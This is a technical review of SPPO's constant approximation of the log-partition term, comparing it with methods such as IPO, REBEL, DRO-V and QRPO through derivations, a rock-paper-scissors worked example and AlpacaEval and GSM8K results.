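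Some sampling errors do not cancel, however many rounds are run. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) studies preference games in which players care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average. Estimates of such risk measures from m samples are biased, which leaves a lasting error of order 1/m. In a simulated game with m = 15, ordinary training levelled off at a squared error of about 10⁻⁴, while a version that estimated and subtracted the bias reached about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

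The plain win rate is an average, so sampling does not bias its estimate, except that SPPO also compares each response with itself. Entropic risk, one of the risk measures Horwitz and colleagues use, is built from the logarithm of an average exponential, so estimates of it are biased in the same way as estimates of log Z(x). SPPO's constant avoids sampling bias, but its error δ(x) does not shrink with more samples. Horwitz and colleagues build their analysis on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose squared loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels.

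The step size and the number of rounds are the most serious departures. At η = 1000, the first term of the lower bound on P(π̄ ≻ π) is 0.0005, so even after infinitely many rounds the theorem would guarantee only that π̄ wins one comparison in 2,000. Early stopping made the steps in the experiments much smaller than η = 1000 implies, but three rounds are too few at any step size. With D = 200 and the best possible η, the bound on the gap is about 16, even though the gap cannot exceed 1.

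### Rock, paper, scissors

The average policy and the last policy can behave very differently, for example in the earlier cycle of A, B and C, whose von Neumann winner π⋆ gives each response a third of the time. If the current policy is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and η = 1, the win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.625 for C, and log Z is 0.5039, so δ is 0.0039.

One exact update gives (0.498, 0.220, 0.282). This raises the KL divergence from the equilibrium, KL(π⋆ ‖ π), from 0.0566 to 0.0605, an increase of exactly δ.

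This follows from the update equation. Averaging the log-ratio over responses from π⋆ gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) = log Z(x) − η · P(π⋆ ≻ π_t) = δ(x) − η · [P(π⋆ ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

The uniform mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against any policy in this game, so the bracket is zero and only δ remains. Since δ is positive for every policy except the uniform one, each update moves a non-uniform policy further from uniform. The distance grows without limit because δ stays above some positive minimum as long as the distance is bounded.

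The table shows further iterations of the exact update at η = 1. The last column gives the gap for the average of all policies so far, including the starting one.

| Updates | Policy (A, B, C) | KL(π⋆ ‖ π) | Gap of the policy | Gap of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.22, 0.28 | 0.061 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
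| 16 | 0.20, 0.62, 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.68, 0.17, 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The policy first shifts towards C, which beats the common response A, then towards B, which beats C, and then back to A. After 24 updates it has gone once around the cycle and is farther from the equilibrium than when it started. The average of the 25 policies is (0.343, 0.350, 0.307), close to the equilibrium. The average's gap rises from 0.25 to 0.27 after two updates, then falls below 0.25 after about five.

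At η = 1000, the first exact update makes the policy answer C every time, and the second and third make it answer B every time. After three rounds, an opponent that always answers A would win every comparison against the policy.

The policy still drifts when η/2 replaces log Z. At η = 1, the first update moves the fitted policy away from the equilibrium by 0.00388, compared with 0.00390 when log Z is exact.

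The drift depends on the preferences. If the von Neumann winner gives every response some probability, each response ties with it, so the bracket is zero for every policy. If one response beats all the others, the update moves towards it as long as η times its winning margin over π_t exceeds δ.

### Why the average still converges

The average converges because no response can gain probability forever. After T exact updates, the log-probability of a response y is

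log π_T(y|x) = log π_0(y|x) + Σ_t [ η · P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z_t(x) ],

where Z_t(x) is the normalising sum in round t. This cannot exceed 0. The win rates of y against the T policies average to its win rate against π̄, and log Z_t(x) is η/2 + δ_t(x). Writing δ̄ for the average of δ_t(x) over the rounds, it follows that

P(y ≻ π̄ | x) ≤ 1/2 + δ̄/η + log(1/π_0(y|x))/(ηT).

If some response kept beating the average by a fixed margin, its weight would grow until its probability exceeded 1.

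Since δ is at most η²/24, the middle term is at most η/24. Choosing η of order 1/√T makes both extra terms of order 1/√T, which recovers the theorem for a single prompt without using Freund and Schapire's bound.

With the exact update in rock, paper, scissors, the normalisation error δ is the distance the current policy drifts in one step, and δ̄/η limits how well the average policy can do. A small η helps the average policy because δ shrinks with η². It also slows the drift of the last policy but does not reverse it.

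### Making the last policy converge

Using the average policy would mean keeping every past model available, so developers use the last one. The convergence results for two methods that build on SPPO also cover only the average. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lets the preference model change between rounds and proves the same 1/√T rate, provided that the preference model stabilizes fast enough. *S-SPPO* changes the judge's probabilities for responses that mean the same thing and proves that the game remains constant-sum.

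One way to make the last policy converge is to pull it towards a reference model. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) does this with magnetic mirror descent, which Tang and colleagues link to RSPO's last-iterate claim. While the reference stays fixed, the policy's distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step if η ≤ α/L², where α is the strength of the pull and L measures how sharply the payoffs change with the policy. This is the equilibrium of the game with the pull included, so another policy could beat it more than half the time in the original game. The method therefore updates the reference periodically to bring the last policy to an equilibrium of the original game.

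*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) also updates the reference policy: it solves the game with a penalty for moving away from the current reference, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The paper proves that the distance to a von Neumann winner never increases and that the last policy converges to a von Neumann winner. The proof assumes that every inner game is solved exactly and that some von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. Under the second assumption, the exact SPPO update always moves away from that winner.

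Liu and colleagues classify SPPO as a method whose last iterate diverges, because its exact update is multiplicative weights. Their argument does not involve SPPO's constant approximation of the log-partition. In a synthetic game with three responses, they compared COMAL with a wide range of published algorithms and found that only COMAL's last policy reached the equilibrium.

Neural networks complicate these proofs because changing their parameters cannot adjust each response's probability separately. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove last-iterate convergence for parameterised policies in the game with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Their guarantee for plain self-play requires that penalty to be strong enough. Their method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy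 of the policy, and the theoretical version of the method converges without that condition.

Nash Prox beat four other methods on a synthetic game whose preferences do not fit a Bradley-Terry model. The other methods' distance from the equilibrium rose and fell during training. SPPO was not one of the four. Nash Prox uses a pairwise loss, so it needs no log-partition term.

Zhang and colleagues instead speed up the convergence of the average policy. Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) takes two steps per round and uses the previous round's win rates to predict the current ones. This lowers the bound on the average policy's gap from 4√D/√T to 4√D/T. They note that last-iterate convergence may fail without regularization in the game, yet their algorithm, like SPPO, outputs the last policy. ONPO also uses a pairwise loss, and they compared it with SPPO on language-model benchmarks rather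 than small games.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated training with IPO. If each round samples from the current policy and also uses it as the reference, minimising IPO's loss gives the exact exponential-weights update, so their results are directly relevant to SPPO without the constant. They prove that aggressive updates on mostly on-policy samples can make the policy oscillate when preferences are cyclic, and collapse onto a few responses when preferences follow a strong ranking. They also characterise the settings that guarantee convergence, which depend on how much of the data comes from the current policy and how far each round moves the reference.

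## Other ways to handle the log-partition term

IPO's loss contains no log-partition term, so it can reach the exact exponential-weights update without a constant approximation. Several other methods aim at the same update, some with an ordinary reward instead of the win rate, and handle log Z(x) in different ways. The table shows what each method subtracts from η times a response's reward and its drawbacks compared with SPPO.

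| Approach | What it subtracts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | η/2 | none |
| Difference of two responses (IPO, REBEL) | nothing, because the term cancels | every training example needs two responses to one prompt |
| Estimate from samples | log of the average of exp(η · reward) over n responses | more responses and judgements |
| Average reward (Kimi K1.5) | η times the average reward of the sampled responses | several responses per prompt |
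| Learned value function (DRO-V) | η · V(x), from a second network | training that network |
| Quantile rewards (QRPO) | log((e^η − 1)/η) | reference responses to rank against |

### Subtracting two responses

Let f(y) again be the log-ratio of response y. Two responses to the same prompt have the same log Z(x), so subtracting one update equation from the other removes it:

f(y) − f(y') = η · [p(y) − p(y')].

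REBEL (Gao and colleagues, 2024) cancels the term and uses a squared loss on the gap between the two sides, with any reward in place of p. Wu and colleagues point out that, when applied to preferences, it is nearly the same algorithm as SPPO, except that SPPO keeps the log-partition term and approximates it. Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) also cancels the term, but with a cross-entropy loss on the win-rate gap. According to Wu and colleagues, its practical version uses DPO's loss instead.

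To compare SPPO with IPO, take one pair in which the judge preferred the first response. Let a be β times the log-ratio of the preferred response and b be β times the log-ratio of the other, where β = 1/η. In Wu and colleagues' notation, the two losses are

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

For any two numbers u and v, u² + v² = ½(u − v)² + ½(u + v)². Setting u = a − 1/2 and v = b + 1/2 gives

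SPPO loss = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

SPPO's pair loss is therefore half the IPO loss plus a term that pushes the average of the two log-ratios toward zero. For example, if a = −1 and b = −2, both responses have become less likely, but their log-ratios differ by 1, so the IPO loss is 0 while the SPPO loss is 4.5.

The constant affects only the second term, which becomes ½(a + b − 1 + 2κ/η)² if another number κ replaces η/2. With κ = log Z(x), this term would pull the average log-ratio of the pair toward −δ(x), the negative of the normalisation error. Under a strict ranking at η = 1000, this target is −493. IPO does not constrain the average, SPPO pulls it toward zero, and the exact update would pull it below zero.

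The second term has another effect when the same response is compared with many others. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often and the first always beats the second. IPO's loss is smallest when a − b = 1. SPPO's loss also includes comparisons of a response with itself, which are ties and pull both log-ratios towards zero, so its loss is smallest when a − b = 1/2 if η is small. More generally, in this notation IPO's minimiser is the exponential-weights update with step size 2η, while SPPO's is close to the update with step size η. The two methods therefore have different step sizes at the same β.

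Wu and colleagues consider the second term important when each prompt has only one pair. They cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO lowers the likelihood of the rejected response but barely changes that of the preferred one. A pairwise loss allows this because it doesn't fix the average of the two log-ratios. The two responses also share the network's parameters, so training that lowers the likelihood of one can lower that of the other.

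In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) give later evidence that the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses can both fall even without a pairwise loss. Their method, QRPO, sets a separate target for each response, as SPPO does, but uses an exact log Z. They tracked log-ratios while training on a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. On average, the preferred responses scored higher than 91 per cent of the starting model's own responses, and the rejected ones higher than 45 per cent. Training at β = 0.1 made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but for β between 0.0001 and 0.01 both became less likely.

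This happens because the exact update raises a response's probability only if its reward exceeds log Z(x)/η. For QRPO's rewards, that threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on the model's own responses, the average likelihood fell at every β they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

The same calculation applies to SPPO's data. If the judge ranks all responses strictly, the best of five random responses exceeds the exact threshold on 73 per cent of prompts at η = 10, but on only about 3 per cent at η = 1000, the step size used in SPPO. At that step size, the exact update would lower the likelihood of the preferred response on almost every prompt. A falling likelihood does not by itself show that a pairwise loss has failed.

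Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where nearly all training responses lose probability and the model has to find better ones by generalising. But in this regime the model improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply. They attribute the decline to probability moving to texts that the loss does not control, and cite Razin and colleagues (2025) on the same drift with pairwise losses. SPPO's second term limits this drift by keeping the sampled responses about as likely as before.

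Cancelling the log-partition term avoids normalisation error but leaves the overall level of the log-ratios for each prompt undetermined. With five responses, for example, the differences between them determine the five log-ratios only up to a shared constant. In the ideal case where the policy can represent any distribution, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determines that constant. With two long responses per prompt, that requirement hardly constrains the policy.

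### Estimating the term from samples

The most direct alternative is the sample estimate from the SPPO paper, an average over B responses from the old policy:

Ẑ(x) = (1/B) · Σ_i exp(η p̂(y_i)).

The logarithm of the estimate Ẑ is too low on average, even when the win rates are exact, because the logarithm is concave. An overestimate raises log Ẑ less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

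The bias is severe when rare responses dominate the sum. Suppose that 1 response in 100 beats all the others, which tie with each other. The rare response has a win rate of 0.995 and the rest have 0.495. At η = 100, log Z(x) is 94.9, and almost all of it comes from the rare response. Five samples miss that response 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 49.5, close to SPPO's constant of 50. Otherwise the estimate is about 97.9, which is slightly too high.

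Missing the rare response also changes the targets. The true log Z gives an ordinary response a target of −45, because probability should shift from it to the rare response, but the estimated log Z usually gives it a target of 0.

When η is large, the best sampled response determines the estimate. At η = 1000, raising a response's win rate by 0.01 makes its exponential about 22,000 times as large, so log Ẑ is close to η times the highest win rate minus log B. As in the earlier example with five responses, the best response gets a target of about log B, whatever its win rate.

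Matrenok and colleagues calculated how many samples a usable estimate needs when the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a large number of samples n, the standard deviation of log Ẑ is approximately

√[ (exp(η²σ²) − 1) / n ].

With σ = 1 and η = 10, n must be around e^100, or roughly 10^43 (the reported order of magnitude is 10^40). Normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, so there is always a rarer response with an even larger exponentiated reward.

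Win rates cannot exceed 1, which makes the problem much milder. For win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same method gives a standard deviation of

√[ ((η/2) · coth(η/2) − 1) / n ],

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, which is close to 1 when η is large. The number of samples required therefore grows in proportion to η instead of exponentially in η².

| Step size η | Error of SPPO's constant under a strict ranking | Fresh responses needed to estimate log Z to within about 0.1 |
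|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 400 |
| 1000 | 493 | 50,000 |

At η = 1, estimating the log-partition term from fresh responses takes about 48 of them per prompt before the typical error falls to the constant's worst-case error. Most of the estimate's error arises because the sample's average win rate varies around one half. A developer can avoid this source of error by reusing the K responses from which SPPO estimates the win rates, since those estimates always average exactly one half. This requires no further calls to the preference model. For five strictly ordered responses, the reused estimates give a log-partition term of 0.540 at η = 1, against a true value of 0.541.

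Reuse does not help at large η because the estimate of log Z still depends on the best of a few responses. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the version with an estimated log Z was the unstable one.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, apply sample estimates to a fixed dataset with several scored responses per prompt. Their formula is

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) · exp(η r(x, y_j)),

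where the sum runs over the dataset's responses to prompt x and π_ref is the model before training. It differs from the estimate above in one respect that matters. It multiplies each exponential by the response's probability, as the exact sum over all texts does, but includes only the few texts in the dataset. The resulting targets ask the new policy to give these few responses a total probability of 1.

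For four responses, each with a log-probability of −200 and a reward near zero, the formula gives log Ẑ ≈ −199, but the true value would be near zero. All four targets are then around +199, so the differences in reward have little effect. If the training code follows the formula as printed, it raises the probability of good and bad responses alike. A plain average of the exponentials would avoid this, but it would be a sound estimate only if the responses came from π_ref.

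Faye and colleagues nevertheless report better results than two earlier methods for scored responses, DRO-V and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). They trained their models on UltraFeedback. With Mistral-7B on held-out prompts from the same dataset, GPT-4o preferred their method's answers to DRO's 88.9 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 57.4 per cent on AlpacaEval and 52.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

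Their ablations are more informative about log Z. Against Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning, the full method won 88.6 per cent of comparisons, and a version without the log Z estimate won 86.7 per cent. Keeping only a quarter of the responses to each prompt, which makes the estimate worse, gave 85.1 per cent. For five of the six models, the worse estimate did less well than no estimate, although the smaller dataset may account for some of the loss. The differences are only a few points, and the tables give no error bars.

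### Subtracting the average reward

The method behind Kimi K1.5, as Xu and colleagues describe it, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward r̄(x). In the notation used here, the loss for each response is

( f(y) − η · [r(x, y) − r̄(x)] )².

Averaging the rewards takes negligible computation once they are available. If the rewards are win rates, the resulting loss is SPPO's, and the average has no sampling noise because the estimated win rates have a mean of exactly 1/2 in every set of sampled responses.

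Using the exact average reward leaves an error of the same form as SPPO's. For any reward, log Z(x) minus η times the average reward under π_t equals KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), which measures how far the exact update moves the policy. This subtraction removes the part of log Z(x) that reflects how easy the prompt is and leaves the part that reflects how much the rewards vary.

The table compares the average with a fixed constant of 1/2 at η = 1, for mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

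| Share of correct answers | log Z(x) | Error with the average reward | Error with the constant 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.059 | −0.341 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.035 | 0.435 |

The negative entry is the dangerous one because on hard problems the constant 1/2 is larger than log Z(x), so training moves probability from the sampled responses to texts the loss does not cover. SPPO's constant is therefore unsafe for raw correctness scores, but it becomes safe if the developer first converts them into win rates by comparing the responses with one another. For example, when one answer in ten is correct, a correct answer has a win rate of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.45. The average win rate is one half, and the constant's error is 0.013.

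At larger step sizes, the average reward approximates the log-partition term poorly on the hardest problems. At η = 10, its error is 6.70 when a tenth of the answers are correct, 4.31 when half are, and 0.89 when nine tenths are. Estimating the average from samples also adds noise. With 16 responses, half of them correct on average, the sample average has a standard deviation of 0.125, close to the error of 0.120 in the table at η = 1.

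### Learning the term as a value function

Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict the term. Their method, DRO-V, was designed for data in which each response has a single score, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. The policy π_θ and the value function V_φ minimise the same loss together:

½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − V_φ(x) − (1/η) · f(y) )² ].

If the loss reaches zero on every response that π_ref can give, V_φ(x) must equal log Z(x)/η, because otherwise the resulting policy's probabilities would not sum to 1. Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the training data covers exactly the responses π_ref can give. Training either network doesn't require first solving for the other, so ordinary gradient descent on both is enough.

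Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the value function can fit information that the policy should learn. With one response per prompt, a sufficiently flexible V_φ can match each response's reward exactly, in which case the loss is zero and the policy learns nothing.

With two responses per prompt, a fully flexible value function turns the loss into a pairwise one. Take SPPO's pair loss and replace the fixed 1/2 with a number V chosen separately for each prompt:

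½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b − 1 + 2V)².

For any a and b, setting V = (1 − a − b)/2 makes the second term zero and leaves half the IPO loss. A learned value function therefore lies between SPPO and IPO. Like SPPO's constant, it limits how much the average log-ratio can move, but this limit weakens as the function becomes better able to fit each prompt separately and its predictions no longer have to agree across similar prompts.

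Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback using 770-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions of T5, an older family of Google language models. Google's PaLM 2 judged the answers. DRO-V won 63.4 per cent of comparisons with KTO at the smaller size and 57.5 per cent at the larger. The researchers tried three regularisation strengths for KTO and kept the best, but ran DRO-V with its default.

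KTO is a relevant baseline because, as Richemond and colleagues note, it assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch. But it also uses a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the log-partition term.

One of their ablations comes closer to testing a single shared value. The value network produced either one number for the whole batch or several values across it. After 10,000 training steps, the one-number version beat the starting model 72.1 per cent of the time, and the several-value version beat it 76.6 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison, the several-value version won 54.9 per cent. This is modest evidence that sharing one number hurts performance. However, the rewards in that experiment were scores whose average differs from prompt to prompt, whereas win rates make that part of log Z(x) constant.

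The main drawback of DRO-V is that it needs a second network to predict the values. When Richemond and colleagues had the policy network predict them as well, the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6 to 55.5 per cent. DRO-V was fairly insensitive to the learning rate, and its win rate stayed between 76.8 and 79.1 per cent when they varied the value network's rate between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

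For SPPO, a value network would have less to learn than in these experiments, because the average win rate is the same for every prompt. The network would only need to predict δ(x)/η, which is at most 0.041 at η = 1.

### Turning rewards into quantiles

QRPO changes the reward so that log Z(x) has a known value. For each prompt, the developer samples reference responses from π_ref and scores them with a reward model. The quantile reward of a response y is the share of reference responses that score no higher than y:

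R_q(x, y) = Pr_{y' ∼ π_ref} [ R(x, y') ≤ R(x, y) ].

A response better than 90 per cent of the reference responses has a quantile reward of 0.9, whether the original scores range from 0 to 1 or from −50 to 50. If ties are rare, the quantile rewards of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The normalising sum is then (e^η − 1)/η, the value that Wu and colleagues found for a strict ranking.

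In QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues write the partition function as β(exp(1/β) − 1), which equals (exp(η) − 1)/η when β = 1/η. If a judge ranks responses strictly, a response's quantile is its win rate against the reference model. QRPO with π_ref = π_t is then SPPO with the exact log Z instead of the approximation η/2.

Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1 in their code, so the term becomes η − log η. The difference is negligible at η = 10 and above, but at η = 1 the shortcut gives 1 instead of 0.541, so the full formula is better for small steps.

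QRPO moves the sampling noise from log Z to the reward. With n reference responses, the estimate of a quantile q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.25 for a median response and n = 4. SPPO's win rate against four opponents has the same noise. The estimated quantile is unbiased, and a squared loss fits the average of its targets, so the noise tends to cancel over many prompts. The bias in a sampled log Z would not cancel.

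Matrenok and colleagues found that using more reference responses steadily improved the model when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on a stronger model's responses, one to three reference responses were nearly enough. They explain that the stronger model's responses have rewards in the sparse upper tail of the reference model's rewards, where more reference responses do not necessarily make the quantile more precise.

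The evidence on performance comes from a comparison of 225 trained models per method. The table gives length-controlled percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length.

| Starting model and training data | QRPO | REBEL | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
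| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

REBEL is the most useful comparison because it used the same reward model as QRPO and a squared loss, but cancelled log Z. QRPO scored 4 to 10 points higher than REBEL in all four settings. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7 per cent of test cases on average, compared with 26.1 per cent for REBEL and 30.2 per cent for DPO. However, QRPO also replaced the raw rewards with quantiles, so the gain could come from the reward scale rather than the treatment of log Z. Matrenok and colleagues did not include SPPO in the comparison. They also left out DRO-V, which trains a value function jointly with the policy, because they compared only simple methods.

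QRPO replaces rewards with quantiles, which have the same spread for every prompt. This removes the error in log Z but discards information about how much the responses differ. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are about equally good and a reward model separates them only in the third decimal place. Their quantile rewards still run from 0 to 1, so QRPO trains on those tiny differences as strongly as on a prompt with one excellent answer and many useless ones. In SPPO, a judge that is 50.1 per cent confident gives win rates close to one half and targets close to zero. SPPO keeps the spread of the win rates, but its approximation of log Z has an error that depends on that spread.

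The formula fails when responses tie exactly. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, they all have a quantile reward of 1 and, at η = 10, a target of +2.3, although no policy can raise the probability of all its responses. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate how often each value occurs and compute Z from those frequencies. SPPO avoids the problem by counting a tie as half a win, which here gives every response a target of zero.

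A developer can also recover some of the lost shape by applying a function h to the quantile, as long as the integral

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(η h(u)) du

is finite. This covers judges who rank responses consistently but with limited confidence. For a judge who favours the better of two responses with probability 0.8, the win rate is h(u) = 0.2 + 0.6u, and the integral gives e^(0.2η)(e^(0.6η) − 1)/(0.6η). SPPO could use that number in place of e^(η/2) if the same confidence applied to every prompt. A preference model's confidence varies between prompts and pairs, so a single function h would again be an approximation.

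Matrenok and colleagues recommend several rounds with a large β (small steps) over one round with a small β (a large step), and this also applies to SPPO's constant. They show that with a fixed reward, N exact rounds at step size η, each starting from the last round's policy, produce the same policy as one round at step size Nη. For small steps, the constant's error grows roughly with the square of the step size, so splitting one step into several reduces the total error. Under a strict ranking, one round at η = 10 has a normalisation error of 2.70, while ten rounds at η = 1 have errors of at most 0.041 each and 0.41 in total. The ten rounds would not reproduce the single step exactly, because SPPO's win rates change as the opponents change between rounds. Each round also needs its own responses, judgements and training run.

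## What the experiments measured

Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for three iterations on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each model after every iteration. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, mostly general instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Because the judge tends to favour long answers, AlpacaEval also computes a length-controlled win rate.

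The results date from 2024, when the leaderboard's strongest entries included Claude 3 Opus and several versions of GPT-4. They are good evidence that SPPO, with η/2 in place of the log-partition term, improves a chat model, but it is much harder to tell from them what the constant contributes.

### Three iterations on AlpacaEval 2.0

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with iterative versions of DPO and IPO. They used the same prompts, preference model and rule for picking a winner and a loser, but tuned each method's hyperparameters separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

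| Model and method | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Average length after iteration 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 | 2,066 |

The text of the SPPO paper gives IPO a best score of 25.45, but that figure isn't in its results table, where the best IPO score is 23.78.

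The first iteration is the cleanest comparison of the three losses because every method starts from the same model. SPPO leads by only about one point in that iteration. From the second iteration on, each method trains on responses from its own previous model, so early differences can grow. By the third iteration, SPPO has kept improving while the other two have got worse, and it leads DPO by 6.2 points and IPO by 8.5.

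A one-point lead is too small to interpret. Tang and colleagues later repeated SPPO on Mistral-7B with the default hyperparameters and got 26.36, 28.38 and 29.17 after the first three iterations. These scores are 1.6, 1.5 and 0.6 points higher than the originals, which gives a rough idea of how much two runs of the same method can differ. The 805 prompts also limit precision, since a win rate near 30 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if every comparison were a plain win or loss.

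The leads at the third iteration are well outside this range, but they depend on how well Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods. Snorkel AI had already published a version of Mistral-7B trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, also using PairRM. Wu and colleagues measured its length-controlled win rate at 26.39, which is 2.2 points above their own best DPO model and 2.1 points below SPPO's final model. The gap between the two DPO implementations was therefore about as large as the gap between SPPO and the better one. Without the length correction, SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model shrinks to 0.8 points (31.02 against 30.22), although Snorkel's answers are about a quarter longer.

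On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, Llama-3-8B with SPPO scored higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.4). A model of its size is unlikely to have been better than either in general. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 65.59 before SPPO training and 65.60 after three iterations. AlpacaEval mainly measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to everyday requests, and SPPO trains for a similar objective.

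### Other benchmarks

Wu and colleagues used three more benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries and works like AlpacaEval. The Open LLM Leaderboard needs no judge model because it averages accuracy over six sets of questions with known answers, including GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

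| Mistral-7B version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Open LLM Leaderboard | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.51 | 12.6 | 65.74 | 41.93 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 7.58 | 20.7 | 66.31 | 36.77 |
| DPO, iteration 3 | 7.09 | – | 64.52 | 32.30 |
| IPO, iteration 3 | – | – | 64.72 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, iteration 1 | 7.21 | 18.7 | 66.67 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, iteration 2 | 7.49 | 20.4 | 66.75 | 44.35 |
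| SPPO, iteration 3 | 7.59 | 23.3 | 66.40 | 42.68 |

SPPO nearly doubled the Arena-Hard score. Its MT-Bench score fell below the starting model's for two iterations and finished 0.08 above it. Wu and colleagues write that they are not certain why the early drop happened.

The GSM8K column is more informative about the loss. PairRM does not specifically reward correct arithmetic, so these scores measure a skill that training did not target. All three models trained with a pairwise loss dropped between 4 and 10 points, while the SPPO model kept its score. A possible explanation is that SPPO's loss holds the average log-ratio of a pair near zero, which limits how far the model drifts. But the DPO and IPO runs also had their own hyperparameters, and larger steps could cause the same drop.

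Llama-3-8B's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 68.37 to 70.29. More than half of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 51.65 to 58.04, and its GSM8K score fell by one point.

### When PairRM is the judge

Wu and colleagues also compared the Mistral models with one another, using PairRM as the judge. Within each method, every iteration beat the previous one, including the third iterations of DPO and IPO, which had done worse than the second when GPT-4 was the judge. SPPO beat IPO in the first two iterations but lost to it in the third.

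*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* attributes IPO's win to PairRM's bias towards long answers. This is plausible, since IPO's third model wrote 2,760 characters on average and SPPO's wrote 2,163. But PairRM's probabilities define the game that SPPO tries to solve, and IPO, which cancels the log-partition term, did better in that game after three rounds. SPPO's constant approximation of that term may have slowed it down, or IPO may have taken larger steps, since with the same β its loss aims at an update with twice the step size.

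The constant makes the fitted policy more cautious than the exact update in following PairRM's preferences. If some of those preferences are wrong, this caution could raise the policy's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a better judge, even though it comes from an error in solving PairRM's game. A good AlpacaEval score is therefore weak evidence that the approximation is accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by drawing 16 answers per prompt and using PairRM to select the best. This raised the AlpacaEval score of the starting model by 5.3 points and that of the model from the third SPPO iteration by 3.6 points. They conclude that SPPO had not over-optimised against PairRM. The result shows that PairRM could still select answers that GPT-4 rated higher, but it covers only three iterations.

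### K = 2 against K = 5, and the constant

The SPPO paper's only ablation study varies K, the number of responses used to estimate the win rate. The text lists K = 2, 3 and 5, but the results table gives K = 2 and K = 5.

| Setting | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Raw win rate, iteration 3 | Average length, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 23.85 | 26.91 | 28.26 | 28.22 | 1,961 |
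| K = 5 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |

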